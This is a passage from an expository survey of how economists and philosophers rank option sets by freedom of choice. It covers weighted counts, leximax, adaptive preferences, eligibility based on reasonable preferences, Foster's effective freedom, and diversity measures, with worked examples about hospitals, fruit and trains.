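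Adjusting the formula won't help. Suppose a measure depends only on the quality of the best option and the number of options, rises with both, and ranks at least one smaller set above a larger one because its best option is better. Now add to both sets an option better than anything in either. Their best options are then equally good, so the larger set moves ahead. The utility-first rule allows such reversals, although Foster writes that all three of the rankings from Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu are safe from them. If a university hospital that both patients like best opens near them, the patient with {c} now has two options and the patient with {e, w} has three. Number breaks the tie, and the second patient becomes the freer one. The cardinality-first rule and the dominance ranking avoid the problem only because they never let quality outweigh number.

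The average also depends, oddly, on options that neither person can choose, because the quality scores depend on how many options there are in X. If the option of quality 6 is in neither person's set and we remove it from X, the quality of A falls from 7 to 6. Both averages are then 4.5, although neither person's option set has changed.

### Giving every option a weight

The reversals occur because these measures use the quality of the best option and ignore the quality of the rest. A *weighted count* gives every option its own weight and adds the weights up:

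F(A) = Σ w(x), summed over every option x in A.

Here the weight w(x) is zero or more, and is larger for options the person likes better. If every weight is 1, the weighted count is the ordinary count. Adding the same option to two sets raises both totals by the same amount, so the ranking can't reverse. Three excellent options score higher than three dreadful ones, and one excellent option scores higher than one dreadful one. A worthless option can have a weight of zero.

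A preference ranking doesn't determine the weights, because many sets of weights fit the same ranking. If the three hospitals have weights of 3, 2 and 1, then {c} and {e, w} tie. With weights of 10, 2 and 1, {c} scores higher, by 10 to 3, and with weights of 4, 3 and 2 it scores lower, by 4 to 5. Two assessors who agree on how patients rank the hospitals can therefore disagree about which patient is freer, unless they can also measure how much better one hospital is than another. Even with agreed weights, enough mediocre options will outweigh an excellent one. Seven hospitals with a weight of 1.5 each, for example, outweigh a single hospital with a weight of 10. And if a red car is as good as a blue one, it adds its full weight even for someone who can already choose the blue one.

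Two other rankings take account of every option's quality without numerical weights. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu studied *leximax*, which compares the best options in the two sets, then the second-best if the best are equally good, and so on. For the three hospitals, weights of 4, 2 and 1 produce the same ranking, because each weight is larger than the sum of the smaller ones. Under Sen's more cautious 1991 proposal, A offers at least as much freedom as B if we can pair each option in B with a different option in A that the person likes at least as well. This is consistent with both of Sen's objections to counting. It also supports the claim that {c, e} offers more freedom than {c, w} when the west hospital is filthy, a claim the three counting axioms rule out.

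The table shows how each complete rule ranks the seven possible sets of hospitals. The sign > means "offers more freedom than", and = means "offers the same freedom as".

| Rule | Ranking when the patient prefers c to e and e to w |
|---|---|
| Cardinality rule | {c, e, w} > {c, e} = {c, w} = {e, w} > {c} = {e} = {w} |
| Indirect utility rule | {c, e, w} = {c, e} = {c, w} = {c} > {e, w} = {e} > {w} |
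| Utility-first rule | {c, e, w} > {c, e} = {c, w} > {c} > {e, w} > {e} > {w} |
| Cardinality-first rule | {c, e, w} > {c, e} = {c, w} > {e, w} > {c} > {e} > {w} |
| Leximax | {c, e, w} > {c, e} > {c, w} > {c} > {e, w} > {e} > {w} |
| Weighted count with weights 3, 2 and 1 | {c, e, w} > {c, e} > {c, w} > {c} = {e, w} > {e} > {w} |

Sen's ranking matches leximax here, except that it leaves {c} and {e, w} unranked. Foster estimates that with five options, Sen's ranking leaves about 15% of comparisons undecided.

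Sen's pairing method still counts a bad option as added freedom. If a set gains a dismal option, we can pair each old option with itself, and the larger set has one left over. Foster notes that Sen later tried to prevent this by saying that one set offers strictly more freedom than another only if it is better at every position, from the best option down. Dismal options then add no freedom, but a good second hospital doesn't either if the patient's favorite stays the same, so the amendment brings back the main defect of the indirect utility rule.

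### Why a small improvement can cause a sudden drop

Puppe shows that this trouble is not just bad luck in the choice of formulas. Many options differ by degrees, like hospitals with shorter or longer waits, and Puppe asks what happens if we want a ranking to meet three conditions:

- *Preference-basedness*. Replacing an option with one that the person likes at least as well never reduces freedom.
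- *Minimal preference for freedom*. Any set with two or more options offers more freedom than at least one smaller set inside it.
- *Continuity*. A tiny change in the options doesn't cause a sudden change in how a set compares with others.

Puppe proves that no ranking can satisfy all three if the person's preferences are complete, meaning that the person can compare any two options.

The tension appears when a patient who cares only about waiting chooses between a hospital with a 10-day wait and one with a 60-day wait. Suppose the longer wait falls to 20 days, then 11, then 10.1. Preference-basedness implies that none of these improvements reduces the patient's freedom. When the wait reaches 10 days, the two hospitals are alike and count as one option in Puppe's framework. Continuity rules out a sudden drop in freedom at that point, so the original pair can't have offered more freedom than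 the 10-day hospital alone.

Leximax and the weighted count give the slower hospital credit, so they must jump somewhere. If the weights rise smoothly as the wait falls, the total for the two hospitals approaches twice the weight of one as they become more alike, then halves when they are identical. An assessor could accept the jump, or give up preference-basedness by letting near-duplicates count for less. Puppe instead allows for people who can't compare some of their options. That makes a continuous ranking possible, but slightly stronger versions of the conditions make it impossible again.

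### Bob stops wanting to be a doctor

So far the person's preferences have stayed the same, but losing an option can change what a person wants. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023) describes Bob, who prefers being a doctor to being a farmer and is free to become either. A new government then bans all universities that teach medicine, and Bob adjusts and comes to prefer farming.

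Bob now has *adaptive preferences*. Costella defines a person's preferences as adaptive if losing the best option in a set causes the person to rank the best remaining option strictly above the lost one. By the indirect utility rule, {doctor, farmer} offers more freedom than {farmer} under Bob's old preferences. Under his new ones, farming is the best option in both sets, so the sets offer equal freedom and the ban doesn't count as a loss.

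The problem is worse for some rankings than others. Leximax and the lexicographic rules still put {doctor, farmer} above {farmer}, because every additional option raises a set's rank. A weighted count does so too, as long as medicine keeps some weight, but the loss can look much smaller. If medicine had a weight of 10 and farming 4, the ban originally took away 10 of Bob's 14 points. If the weights are now 1 and 10, it took away 1 of 11. His score for farming alone has also risen from 4 to 10, though he has no new opportunities.

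Many writers respond by replacing Bob's actual preferences with those a reasonable person might hold. Costella thinks this is unnecessary, because Bob's actual preferences contain enough information if we use them differently.

### Costella's reply

Costella starts from an idea of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, that choosing lets people express who they are. Bob's decision to become a doctor shows what he cares about only if he could have done something else. Costella calls this the *self-expressive value* of an option set, and argues that an unchosen option adds to it if and only if it meets three conditions:

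- The person can compare it with the best option in the set. Bob can compare medicine with farming, but not with being the number nine.
- The person is not indifferent between the two. Someone who would happily toss a coin between an espresso and an americano isn't trying to express anything by choosing.
- It is not *dominatedly worse* than the best option, meaning worse by every one of the person's relevant cares and concerns. Bob has no concern that favors being beaten to death over a fulfilling life, so turning down a beating expresses nothing that choosing the fulfilling life doesn't already express.

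The best option also counts. To rank two sets, Costella pools their options, works out which ones count, and sees how many of those each set contains.

Suppose Bob cares about healing people and working outdoors. Medicine scores 9 for healing and 1 for the outdoors, while farming scores 2 and 8. At first Bob gives healing a weight of 0.7 and the outdoors 0.3, so medicine wins by 6.6 to 3.8. After the ban he reverses the weights, and farming wins by 6.2 to 3.4. But medicine is still better for healing, so farming doesn't dominate it. Both before and after he adapts, {doctor, farmer} contains two options that count and {farmer} contains one, so the ban reduces Bob's freedom whichever preferences we use.

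To argue that this works generally, Costella looks at how other philosophers and economists define adaptive preferences. On some accounts, people change how much weight they give to their concerns, as Bob does here. On others, including Jon Elster's, the person would still choose the lost option if it came back. Costella argues that on all of these accounts, each concern still ranks the options as it did before, so at least one concern still favors the lost option.

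### Whether the reply succeeds

The reply handles Bob's case well, but it depends less on preferences than Costella suggests. Imagine that Bob's neighbor Carl has always thought farming better than medicine in every way that matters to him. Bob and Carl now both rank farming above medicine. On Costella's account, the ban reduces Bob's self-expressive value but not Carl's, a difference that an assessor couldn't detect from their rankings alone.

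Costella accepts that the third condition requires some knowledge of people's concerns, though less than a theory of reasonable preferences would need. She adds that even this knowledge is unnecessary for adaptive preferences, because they meet the condition by definition. But then the assessor must already know that Bob's preference is adaptive and Carl's isn't. This is a weakness, because one of the advantages Costella claims is that nobody needs to identify adaptive preferences. The assessor has to ask about either the men's concerns or their history.

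Indifference causes a different problem. Suppose Bob adapts only halfway and gives healing and the outdoors equal weight. Medicine and farming then score 5 each, so he is indifferent between them, and having medicine as well as farming adds no self-expressive value. The ban therefore reduces the self-expressive value of his options if he leans slightly toward either career, but not if he is indifferent. Costella can reply that an option may add to Bob's freedom without adding to self-expression, and she says that self-expression is only one reason freedom is valuable. That reply weakens the objection, but it also means that a ranking based on self-expression alone would leave out Bob's loss of freedom.

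The third condition also has an awkward exception. Costella imagines Chris, who thinks steak tastes worse than noodles with tofu and is worse for the environment and for animals. Having steak on the menu still lets him take a stand by refusing it. Costella answers that this works only because other people like steak, and that steak would probably add nothing in a society without meat eaters. The answer is plausible, but it makes the value of Chris's menu depend on what other people want, which his own preferences don't reveal either.

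The most serious limit arises when society has shaped people's concerns themselves. Costella calls this *higher-order adaptation* and gives the example of a woman in a conservative society who judges a miniskirt worse than a long dress by every standard she holds. Costella concedes that the miniskirt may add to her freedom even though it adds nothing to her self-expression, and treats the case as a separate problem.

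The line between the two problems isn't always clear. Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* describes a woman who seems to have thought that abuse was painful and bad but simply part of women's lot, and did not yet see it as a violation of her rights. Costella's test could still give credit for the option of a life without abuse, because that life would satisfy her wish to avoid pain. It would give no credit for that option to someone who had learned to see submission as better in every respect. If Jill's society had taught her that engineering was wrong for a woman by every standard she held, closing the profession to her would likewise take away no self-expressive value.

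## Counting only options a reasonable person might choose

The cardinality rule counts a hospital without surgeons as adding to a patient's freedom. A ranking based on Bob's current preferences can miss the loss of a career he has stopped wanting. To avoid both faults, some economists count an option as adding freedom only if it is *eligible*, meaning that some reasonable person could rank it best in the set, whatever the person in question prefers. The idea goes back to Jones and Sugden's *Evaluating choice* (1982). Sugden returned to it in *The Metric of Opportunity* (1998), and Pattanaik and Xu built formal rankings on it in *On Preference and Freedom* (1998).

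### A good apple, a good orange and a rotten apple

Suppose a guest may take one piece of fruit from a bowl that holds a good apple (a), a good orange (o) and a rotten apple (r). Reasonable people may prefer either the good apple or the orange, but they all put the rotten apple last, so the reasonable rankings are a > o > r and o > a > r. The good apple and the orange are eligible because each is ranked first in one of these, and the rotten apple is not. Removing the rotten apple therefore doesn't reduce the guest's freedom, but removing the orange does, even if this guest always eats apples. Under the cardinality rule, removing the rotten apple would also reduce freedom, while under the indirect utility rule, removing the orange would not reduce it for a guest who prefers the good apple.

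Whether an option is eligible depends on what else is in the set. If the rotten apple r is the only fruit in the bowl, it is the best one there, so a simple count of eligible options would give {r} a score of 1, the same as {a}. We can avoid this by pooling the two sets before we test for eligibility. No reasonable person would pick r from {a, r}, so {a} scores 1 and {r} scores 0.

Ties cause another difficulty. Suppose the bowl holds two identical good apples. Removing either one is no loss, but removing both is. If an eligible option only has to tie for best, both apples count, and the duplicate raises the score. If it has to beat every other option, neither apple counts. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, consider allowing only rankings without ties. But they point out that for any list of rankings with ties, some list without ties picks out the same options.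 For example, if one apple lover prefers the left apple and another prefers the right, both apples count again.

### Not knowing what one will want

The economist David Kreps arrived at much the same structure in 1979 from a different question. He considered a person who chooses a menu today and an option from it tomorrow, but doesn't yet know what they will want tomorrow. Such a person has reason to prefer a flexible menu.

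Nehring and Puppe (1999), in *On the multi-preference approach to evaluating opportunities*, restate Kreps's result for comparisons between a set and a larger set containing it. They assume that adding options never makes a set worse, and that an option that improves a set also improves every smaller set inside it. Any ranking that meets both conditions can be described as if the person had a list of possible preferences, where an option adds value exactly when it would be the single best option under at least one of them.

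The value an option adds therefore depends on what else is in the set. An orange improves a bowl of apples but not a bowl that already has a better orange, whereas an apple improves the second bowl but not the first. A weighted count can't reproduce this, because each option's weight stays the same from set to set.

Nehring and Puppe also distinguish flexibility from freedom. If only flexibility matters, the list should contain the preferences the person will probably have. If freedom matters for its own sake, the list may include any reasonable preference, even one the person is certain never to hold. Closing the temples doesn't reduce the flexibility of an atheist who sees no chance of ever wanting to worship, but it does remove an option that a reasonable person might choose.

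Kenneth Arrow, writing in 1995, turned flexibility into a number:

V(A) = E[max U(x, θ)], where the maximum is over the options x in A.

Here θ stands for the preferences the person turns out to have, U(x, θ) is the utility of option x under those preferences, and E is the average over θ, weighted by probability. Suppose the guest gives their favorite fruit a utility of 10, the other good fruit 6 and the rotten apple 0, and is equally likely to want an apple or an orange. Then {a} scores 8, because the guest gets 10 half the time and 6 the other half. {a, o} scores 10, and adding the rotten apple leaves it at 10. If the chance of wanting an apple rises to 90%, {a} scores 9.6, and adding the orange raises the score by only 0.4. Adding the temple to the atheist's options doesn't raise the score at all.

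Suppes, in *Maximizing freedom of decision*, discusses a similar model, in which a set is worth the highest expected utility of any single decision in it. He objects that a person who ranks sets this way is "eliminating the concept of freedom" and keeping only expected utility. In that model the guest has to pick a fruit before knowing which they will want, so {a, o} is worth 8, no more than {a}. In Arrow's model the guest picks afterwards, so {a, o} is worth 10. Arrow's formula therefore gives the second fruit some credit, but only instrumental credit, so people who value freedom for its own sake can still raise Suppes's objection.

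### Effective freedom

Foster's *effective freedom ranking* compares option sets using a person's possible preferences, without probabilities or utilities. Set A offers at least as much freedom as set B if, under every possible preference, the best option in A is at least as good as the best in B. A offers strictly more if its best option is also better than B's under at least one of those preferences. This answers Foster's own question about how unchosen options can benefit anyone. Having teaching as an option makes Jill freer if she might come to prefer it to engineering, but not if every preference she might have favors engineering.

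Foster's example is Kamala, a Bollywood fan who on some nights wants dancing without fights and on others wants fights without dancing. Film w has five more dance scenes than fight scenes, film y has equal numbers, and film z has three more fight scenes than dance scenes. Film x falls between w and y. Her ranking of any two films reverses with her mood, but {w, z} still offers more effective freedom than {x, y} because it contains her favorite of the four in either mood.

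Film y adds nothing to {w, z}, since Kamala wouldn't pick it in either mood. But suppose she had to book before knowing her mood. In scenes of the kind she turns out to want, w could leave her five below even and z three below, while y would never leave her below even. If she is cautious, she might book y. The eligibility test therefore assumes that people learn what they want before they choose.

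Sen proposed a stricter ranking for cases where they don't. It puts A at least as high as B only if a single option in A is at least as good as everything in B under every preference. Foster notes that this ranking often can't compare a set with itself. For example, it can't compare {w, z} with itself, because neither film is at least as good as the other in both moods.

### From one possible preference to all of them

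Effective freedom leaves many sets unranked, so Foster also gives a complete measure. It counts the options in A, plus every other option in X, the collection of all the options under discussion, for which A contains an option at least as good, whichever preference the person turns out to have. The table gives the scores for the fruit bowl.

| Option set | One possible preference, a > o > r | Two, a > o > r and o > a > r | All six strict rankings |
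|---|---|---|---|
| {a, o, r} | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| {a, o} | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| {a, r} | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| {o, r} | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| {a} | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| {o} | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| {r} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With one possible preference, the scores give the indirect utility rule, because a set can replace everything ranked below its best option. With all six possible preferences, they give the cardinality rule, because any fruit missing from the bowl is the favorite under some preference, so a set can replace only its own members. For the same reason, the effective freedom ranking reduces to set inclusion when we admit every preference, so A offers at least as much freedom as B only if it contains B. With the two reasonable preferences, the results lie between these extremes. Adding the orange to the apple increases freedom, but adding the rotten apple to either does not.

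Unlike the effective freedom ranking, the complete measure has the weakness that its scores depend on options that nobody can have. Suppose X also includes ten bruised apples that are out of reach. Everyone prefers the good apple to the bruised ones, but apple lovers prefer even a bruised apple to an orange. The good apple can now replace ten more options and the orange can't, so {a} rises from 2 to 12 while {o} stays at 2, even though neither guest's choice has changed.

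Arrow's formula can also turn into a count. Let X have n options, and let the utility of an option be the number of options it matches or beats, so the favorite scores n and the least liked scores 1. Now assume that all strict rankings are equally likely. A set of k options then holds k scores drawn at random from 1 to n. The other n − k scores fall into k + 1 gaps: one above the highest score in the set, one below the lowest, and the rest in between. By symmetry each gap contains (n − k)/(k + 1) scores on average, so the highest score in the set is on average that far below n:

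V(A) = n − (n − k)/(k + 1) = k(n + 1)/(k + 1).

This depends only on k and rises with it, so the formula ranks sets by their number of options. For three fruits, a single fruit scores 2, a pair scores 8/3 and the full set scores 3. Unlike in a simple count, each added option raises the score by less than the one before. When n is 100, the second option adds about 17 points and the eleventh adds less than one.

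Foster takes the result to expose the unrealistic assumptions behind plain counting.

Three of the six rankings can produce the same result. If a > o > r, o > r > a and r > a > o are equally likely, the scores are again 2, 8/3 and 3. The other three, a > r > o, r > o > a and o > a > r, give the same scores if they are equally likely. An assessor who knew only how a guest ranks bowls of fruit couldn't tell which set of tastes the guest had in mind. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, removed this ambiguity from Kreps's model by letting menus include lotteries, but real menus seldom include them.

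### Essential options, and why the ranking can go in circles

Puppe and Xu call an option *essential* in a set if removing it would leave the person with less freedom. They assume that every set has at least one essential option, and that an option essential in a set stays essential when other options are removed. If freedom depends on a list of reasonable preferences, the essential options are those that at least one of these preferences ranks first or tied for first.

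To compare A and B, Puppe and Xu pool the two sets, find the essential options in the pool, and ask which set contains more of them. Their rule reduces to the cardinality rule if every option is always essential, and to the indirect utility rule if every set has exactly one essential option.

The method works for the bowl we began with, but it fails if we replace the rotten apple with a bruised one (b). Apple lovers rank a > b > o, and orange lovers rank o > a > b. The method ranks {b} and {o} as equally free, because apple lovers prefer b and orange lovers prefer o. It ranks {o} and {a} as equally free for the same reason. Equal freedom should be transitive, so {a} and {b} should be equally free too. But the method ranks {a} as freer than {b}, because everyone prefers the good apple to the bruised one.

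With more fruit, the ranking forms a cycle. Puppe and Xu give an abstract example with six options, which we can picture as one good apple, three bruised apples of different varieties, and two kinds of orange. Apple lovers all like the good apple best, then one or another of the bruised ones, then the oranges. Orange lovers put one or the other orange first and the bruised apples last.

- The three bruised apples beat the two oranges, by 3 to 2.
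- The two oranges beat the good apple, by 2 to 1.
- The good apple beats the three bruised apples, by 1 to 0, because nobody would take a bruised apple when the good one is there.

Puppe and Xu prove that the ranking is transitive only under a demanding condition. If two options are both essential in a set, then either both or neither must be essential in any larger set containing it. The bruised apple and the orange violate this condition because adding the good apple makes the bruised apple inessential but not the orange. The condition holds only if the options fall into tiers, where any option in a higher tier makes every option in a lower one inessential. To compare two sets, we find the highest tier represented in either set and count the options each has in that tier. The good fruit and the rotten apple form two such tiers, which is why the ranking had no problem with the first bowl.

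Puppe and Xu observe that the tiers need not match the person's own preferences. Someone with definite tastes might still regard every possible ranking as reasonable, in which case all options share one tier and the measure reduces to counting them. This makes the measure consistent but defeats much of its purpose, which was to improve on counting. They conclude from the method's "impossibility flavor" that more information is needed, such as how similar the options are.

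Pattanaik and Xu's 1998 paper includes a different rule, which counts the options that are eligible in their own set and would still be eligible if added, one at a time, to the other set. Puppe and Xu show that the two rules can disagree even when everyone accepts the same list of preferences. Suppose four reasonable people rank five options, from best to worst, as x p q y z, x y z q p, p z y q x and q y x z p. In the pool of all five, only x, p and q are anyone's favorite, so by Puppe and Xu's rule {p, q} beats {x, y, z} by 2 to 1. But y and z each become someone's favorite when added alone to {p, q}, so by the 1998 rule {x, y, z} wins by 3 to 2. The 1998 rule also has the first problem, since it gives the same two ties and one win for the good apple, the bruised apple and the orange.

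Effective freedom avoids these contradictions by ranking {a} above {b} and leaving both unranked against {o}, rather than tied with it. That seems the better description, because the orange suits a different taste and so doesn't offer the same freedom as either apple.

### Who decides what is reasonable

All these methods need a list of reasonable preferences, and whoever writes the list settles much of the ranking. A short list brings back the faults of the indirect utility rule, and a long one brings back those of counting. For example, some people want rotten apples for compost, and if that makes the preference reasonable, the rotten apple counts as an eligible option.

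Costella divides the proposed answers into substantive and procedural ones. A substantive answer sets a standard for what the preferences may be. The standard might come from an objective theory of what is worth wanting, or from the preferences that the person could hold in the future, that their social group holds, or that a sufficient share of society holds. Critics object that none of these standards is generally accepted.

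Some of these standards also give bad results. Suppose a preference counts as reasonable if at least 5% of people hold it. Banning a faith that 3% of people practice would then reduce nobody's freedom, not even the believers'. If the social group sets the standard, a society that has taught every woman to reject engineering can close the profession to Jill without reducing her freedom. An objective theory could handle both cases, but a government that wrote its own theory would count only the options it approved of, which is the circularity Carter warned about.

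*What We Desire, What We Have Reason to Desire* (Sugden, 2006) contrasts Sen's view with John Stuart Mill's and says that Sen looks to a democratic political process to settle what people have reason to desire. Public debate is certainly better than an official's private list, but a majority can also leave out a minority's faith, and the freedom of minorities is one of the things we would most want the measure to reflect.

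A procedural answer depends on how a person's preferences relate to the rest of what they care about. In *Agency, freedom and choice*, Binder (2011) starts from freedom's *agency value*, its role in letting people reflect on their motives and shape their lives to fit them. She argues that neglecting this value causes the "happy slave problem", in which slaves who have come to want only what their masters allow seem fully free. In a 2019 book, she concludes that a measure of freedom must account for the values behind people's overall preferences, not just the preferences themselves.

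Costella describes the resulting two-step definition. The first step ranks one option above another only if it ranks no lower on any of the person's values. The second step counts as reasonable every complete and consistent ranking that agrees with this partial one.

Bob's scores for healing and the outdoors are again 9 and 1 for medicine, and 2 and 8 for farming. A clerk's job that scores 1 and 1 doesn't beat medicine or farming on either value, so it can't come first in any reasonable ranking. Medicine and farming each beat the other on one value, so either can come first, and both are eligible. Both stay eligible after Bob has talked himself into farming, without anyone having to decide whether medicine is objectively worth wanting.

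However, the procedure also counts some mediocre compromises. Suppose Bob could deliver medicines by van, a job that scores 3 on both healing and the outdoors. It beats medicine on the outdoors and farming on healing, so some reasonable ranking puts it first. But if we can add up Bob's scores, no weighting of his values makes it his best option, because medicine beats it whenever healing gets more than a quarter of the weight, and farming beats it whenever healing gets less than five sixths. Binder could reply that people often can't put their values on a common scale. She compares forming one preference from several identities to a group decision, and groups are known to have trouble combining their members' rankings into a consistent one.

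Costella objects on practical grounds that people may not know how the options rank under each of their values, and that it is hard for anyone else to find out. Higher-order adaptation is a problem here too, since Binder's procedure would confirm whatever values society had taught.

### Whether opportunity of this kind can be measured

Sugden was at first more hopeful. His *Measuring Opportunity* argued for measuring how much opportunity people have to satisfy preferences in general, rather than the ones they actually have, because real people often lack stable or consistent preferences. The paper also followed Hume in holding that reason can't appraise desires, which leaves no obvious ground for excluding any preference as unreasonable.

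Sugden (2003), in *Opportunity as a space for individuality*, concluded that opportunity of this kind is valuable but impossible to measure. If opportunity matters because it gives people room to develop in their own way, then some of its value lies in preferences that nobody has formed yet, which are hard to list in advance. A list of plausible careers written in 1880, however careful, would have left out film editing. What people come to want also depends on what earlier generations were free to try, so a restrictive society will produce a short list of reasonable options and then score well against it. Sugden (2010), in *Opportunity as mutual advantage*, similarly argues that measures based on the contents of an option set miss "open-ended aspects of opportunity that liberals should value".

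One reply is that the argument rules out a complete measure but not every comparison. If one set contains another, it offers at least as much freedom on any list of preferences, including lists that nobody can write yet. Under effective freedom, adding preferences may also leave two sets unranked, but it can't reverse a strict ranking. If A offers strictly more than B on today's list, B falls short of A under at least one preference, and it still falls short under that one however many others we add. For example, admitting the compost maker means that we can no longer rank {a} above {r}, but it doesn't make {r} the freer set.

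Arrow would not have accepted a partial ranking, because he held that a concept of freedom has no operational meaning unless it ranks every pair of sets. That demand seems too strong, since an assessor can reject a hospital without surgeons while remaining unsure whether two good hospitals in one town offer more than a single better one in another. But an authority dividing a budget between the two towns needs an answer, which effective freedom may not provide.

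Sugden stopped looking for a measure of this kind but kept opportunity as a standard. In the 2010 paper, he proposes a conception of opportunity that doesn't require specifying option sets, and he treats fairness between people as a matter of real income. In later work, he judges social arrangements by an "Opportunity Criterion" that doesn't refer to preferences. Christian Schubert objected that not everyone would agree to this approach, since some people want to limit their own future options to develop as they wish. Sugden replied in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* that his account leaves room for self-development, and that the wish to bind oneself is rarer than Schubert suggests.

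## Measuring how different the options are

A traveler who can take a blue train or a red train has two options, and so does a traveler who can take a blue train or a red bus. Most people would say the second traveler has more choice, because the two trains are near-duplicates for anyone who doesn't care about color. Weighting the options by quality doesn't capture this difference, since the red train may be as good as the red bus.

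The comparison conflicts with the independence axiom, just as the example of the red and blue cars did. Under that axiom, if {red train} and {red bus} offer the same freedom, they must still do so after the blue train is added to both. Rejecting the no-choice axiom, as Sen does, doesn't remove the conflict. Even if a better single option offers more freedom than a worse one, this traveler may like the red train and the red bus equally well. The conflict comes from the independence axiom, which ignores whether a new option resembles one already in the set. Van Hees reports that Pattanaik and Xu agreed and suggested dropping the axiom.

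Most of the rankings economists then proposed leave out the chooser's preferences. Van Hees defends this by arguing that preferences help determine how valuable a person's freedom is, but not how much freedom they have. Carter agrees about preferences but denies that the diversity of options affects a person's freedom.

### Ranges and groups

Klemisch-Ahlert, in *Freedom of choice* (1993), treats options as points in a space and ranks a set by its *range*, the region that contains the options and everything between them. On a line, this is the stretch from one end option to the other. Suppose political opinions are numbered from 0 on the far left to 10 on the far right. A country that permits only opinions 0 and 10 has the same range as a country that permits all eleven.

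Van Hees finds it odd to say that both countries offer the same freedom of speech. Klemisch-Ahlert accepts the result, because she thinks this freedom depends mainly on which extreme opinions a state allows. But van Hees points out that a country banning only the far right then ranks below one banning everything except the two extremes. On our scale, the first country permits opinions 0 to 9, a range of 9, while the second permits only 0 and 10, a range of 10.

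Pattanaik and Xu (2000), in *On diversity and freedom of choice*, stayed closer to counting. They assume that any two options are either similar or not. Their measure is the smallest number of groups into which we can sort the set so that all the options in each group are similar to one another. Two trains make one group, a train and a bus make two, and adding another train to either set doesn't change the count. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002), in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, give an example in which x is similar to y and y to z, but x is not similar to z. Both {x, z} and {x, y, z} then make two groups, so adding y to {x, z} doesn't increase the measure.

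Pattanaik and Xu proved that only this ranking satisfies three axioms. The first is the no-choice axiom. Under the second, adding an option to a set of mutually similar options increases freedom if the new option is dissimilar to at least one of them, and otherwise leaves freedom unchanged. The third replaces independence. Under the third, if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and C at least as much as D, then A and C together offer at least as much as B and D together, provided that C and D each consist of similar options, neither overlaps with the set it joins, and adding C to A increases the number of groups. Because of the last condition, the axiom doesn't apply when we add only another train to A.

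A weakness of this method is that it ignores degrees of similarity. Van Hees objects that a blue train and a red bus make two groups, and so do a blue train and a glass of red wine, although the wine is far less like the train than the bus is. If no two options are similar, the measure is the same as counting the options. The method also needs a sharp line between similar and dissimilar. If temperatures within one degree of each other are similar, then 20 °C and 21 °C make one group, but 20 °C and 21.1 °C make two, as many as 20 °C and 35 °C.

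Rosenbaum (2000), in *On Measuring Freedom*, conceives of freedom as the range of actions open to a person and measures it by the greatest distance between any two options in the set. Options can therefore differ by degrees, so a train and a glass of wine differ more than a train and a bus. But options between the two furthest apart again don't affect the measure, and the two countries with different speech laws still score the same. According to van Hees, Rosenbaum acknowledges the problem and thinks the measure might also have to include the number of options.

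### Counting attributes instead of options

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, start from what the options have in common. They wrote mainly about the diversity of biological species, but their method works for any collection of objects. We list the attributes that matter, give each a weight of zero or more, and add up the weights of the attributes found in the set:

v(S) = Σ λ(A), summed over every attribute A that at least one option in S has.

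Here λ(A) is the weight of attribute A, which counts once however many options have the attribute. Suppose running on rails and running on roads each have a weight of 5, while being blue and being red each have a weight of 1. The blue train alone scores 6. Adding the red train brings in only a new color, so the score rises to 7. Adding the red bus instead brings in a new color and a new way of traveling, so the score rises to 12. An option never adds more to a set than to one of its subsets, because the larger set already has every attribute found in the subset.

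Finding the weights is hard. Nehring and Puppe point out in *Diversity* that any group of options might share some attribute, so n options allow for 2ⁿ − 1 different attributes. For twenty options, that is 1,048,575. It would be much easier to work from the distances between pairs, since twenty options make only 190 pairs. Nehring and Puppe show that distances are enough in some cases, for example when the attributes nest inside each other as biological classes do. In other cases, distances leave out something important. The example of flats below is adapted from an abstract one in the same survey.

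| Flat | Garden | Pets allowed | Balcony | Parking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | no | no |
| B | no | no | yes | yes |
| C | yes | no | yes | no |
| D | no | yes | yes | no |
| E | yes | no | no | yes |

Any two flats in {A, B, C, D} differ in exactly two features, and so do any two flats in {A, B, C, E}. A measure based only on how many features each pair of flats differs in therefore gives both sets the same score. But a tenant with a dog can live in one flat in the first set and none in the second.

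Biologists also often measure diversity by the share of the population that belongs to each type. One common index is 1 divided by the probability that two random draws are of the same type. If nine of ten daily departures are trains and one is a bus, the index is 1/(0.9² + 0.1²), or about 1.2. With one train and one bus, it is 2. Adding near-duplicates can therefore lower the score, which would discourage padding the option set, but canceling eight of the nine trains would count as an increase in freedom.

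### Ranking pairs without numbers

Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, doubt that anyone can supply precise distances or weights. They think most biologists would agree that a chimpanzee and a bee differ more than a trout and a salmon, but not that they differ exactly twice as much. Their own method needs only a ranking of pairs from most to least dissimilar. It compares sets by their most dissimilar pair, so it is Rosenbaum's rule without the numbers. They prove that no other transitive ranking satisfies these three axioms:

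- Sets of two options rank by how dissimilar the two options are.
- Adding options never reduces diversity.
- If A is at least as diverse as B and C together, as B and D together, and as C and D together, then A is at least as diverse as B, C and D together. (The axiom also holds with "more diverse" throughout.)

In Bervoets and Gravel's example, a person can travel by foot, bike, car or train, and the most dissimilar pair is foot and train. The set {foot, train} therefore counts as being as diverse as the set of all four, a result they themselves call somewhat counterintuitive. The third axiom is the one to question, because it never lets several moderate differences outweigh a single large one. Since {foot, train} is more diverse than {bike, car}, {bike, train} and {car, train}, the axiom makes it more diverse than {bike, car, train}. Breaking ties by the second most dissimilar pair would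 rank the full set above {foot, train}, but would still rank {bike, car, train} below it.

A dreadful option can also increase diversity by being unlike everything else. Bervoets and Gravel's example is being beheaded at dawn. To exclude such options, they give a second version of their ranking that uses only eligible options, those that a reasonable person might choose. But adding an option can then lower measured freedom. Suppose a bowl holds a bruised apple and an orange, both eligible. Adding a good apple makes the bruised one ineligible, and if the good apple is more like the orange than the bruised one was, measured freedom falls. Bervoets and Gravel concede that this limits the ranking's usefulness.

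### Impossibility results for distance-based rankings

Van Hees asked whether we could repair the independence axiom by taking distances into account. His *restricted independence* applies when we add the same option to two sets, A and B. If A and B offered the same freedom before, the set farther from the new option now offers more, and if both are equally far from it, they still offer the same freedom. If A offered more freedom than B before, it still does, provided the new option is at least as far from A as from B.

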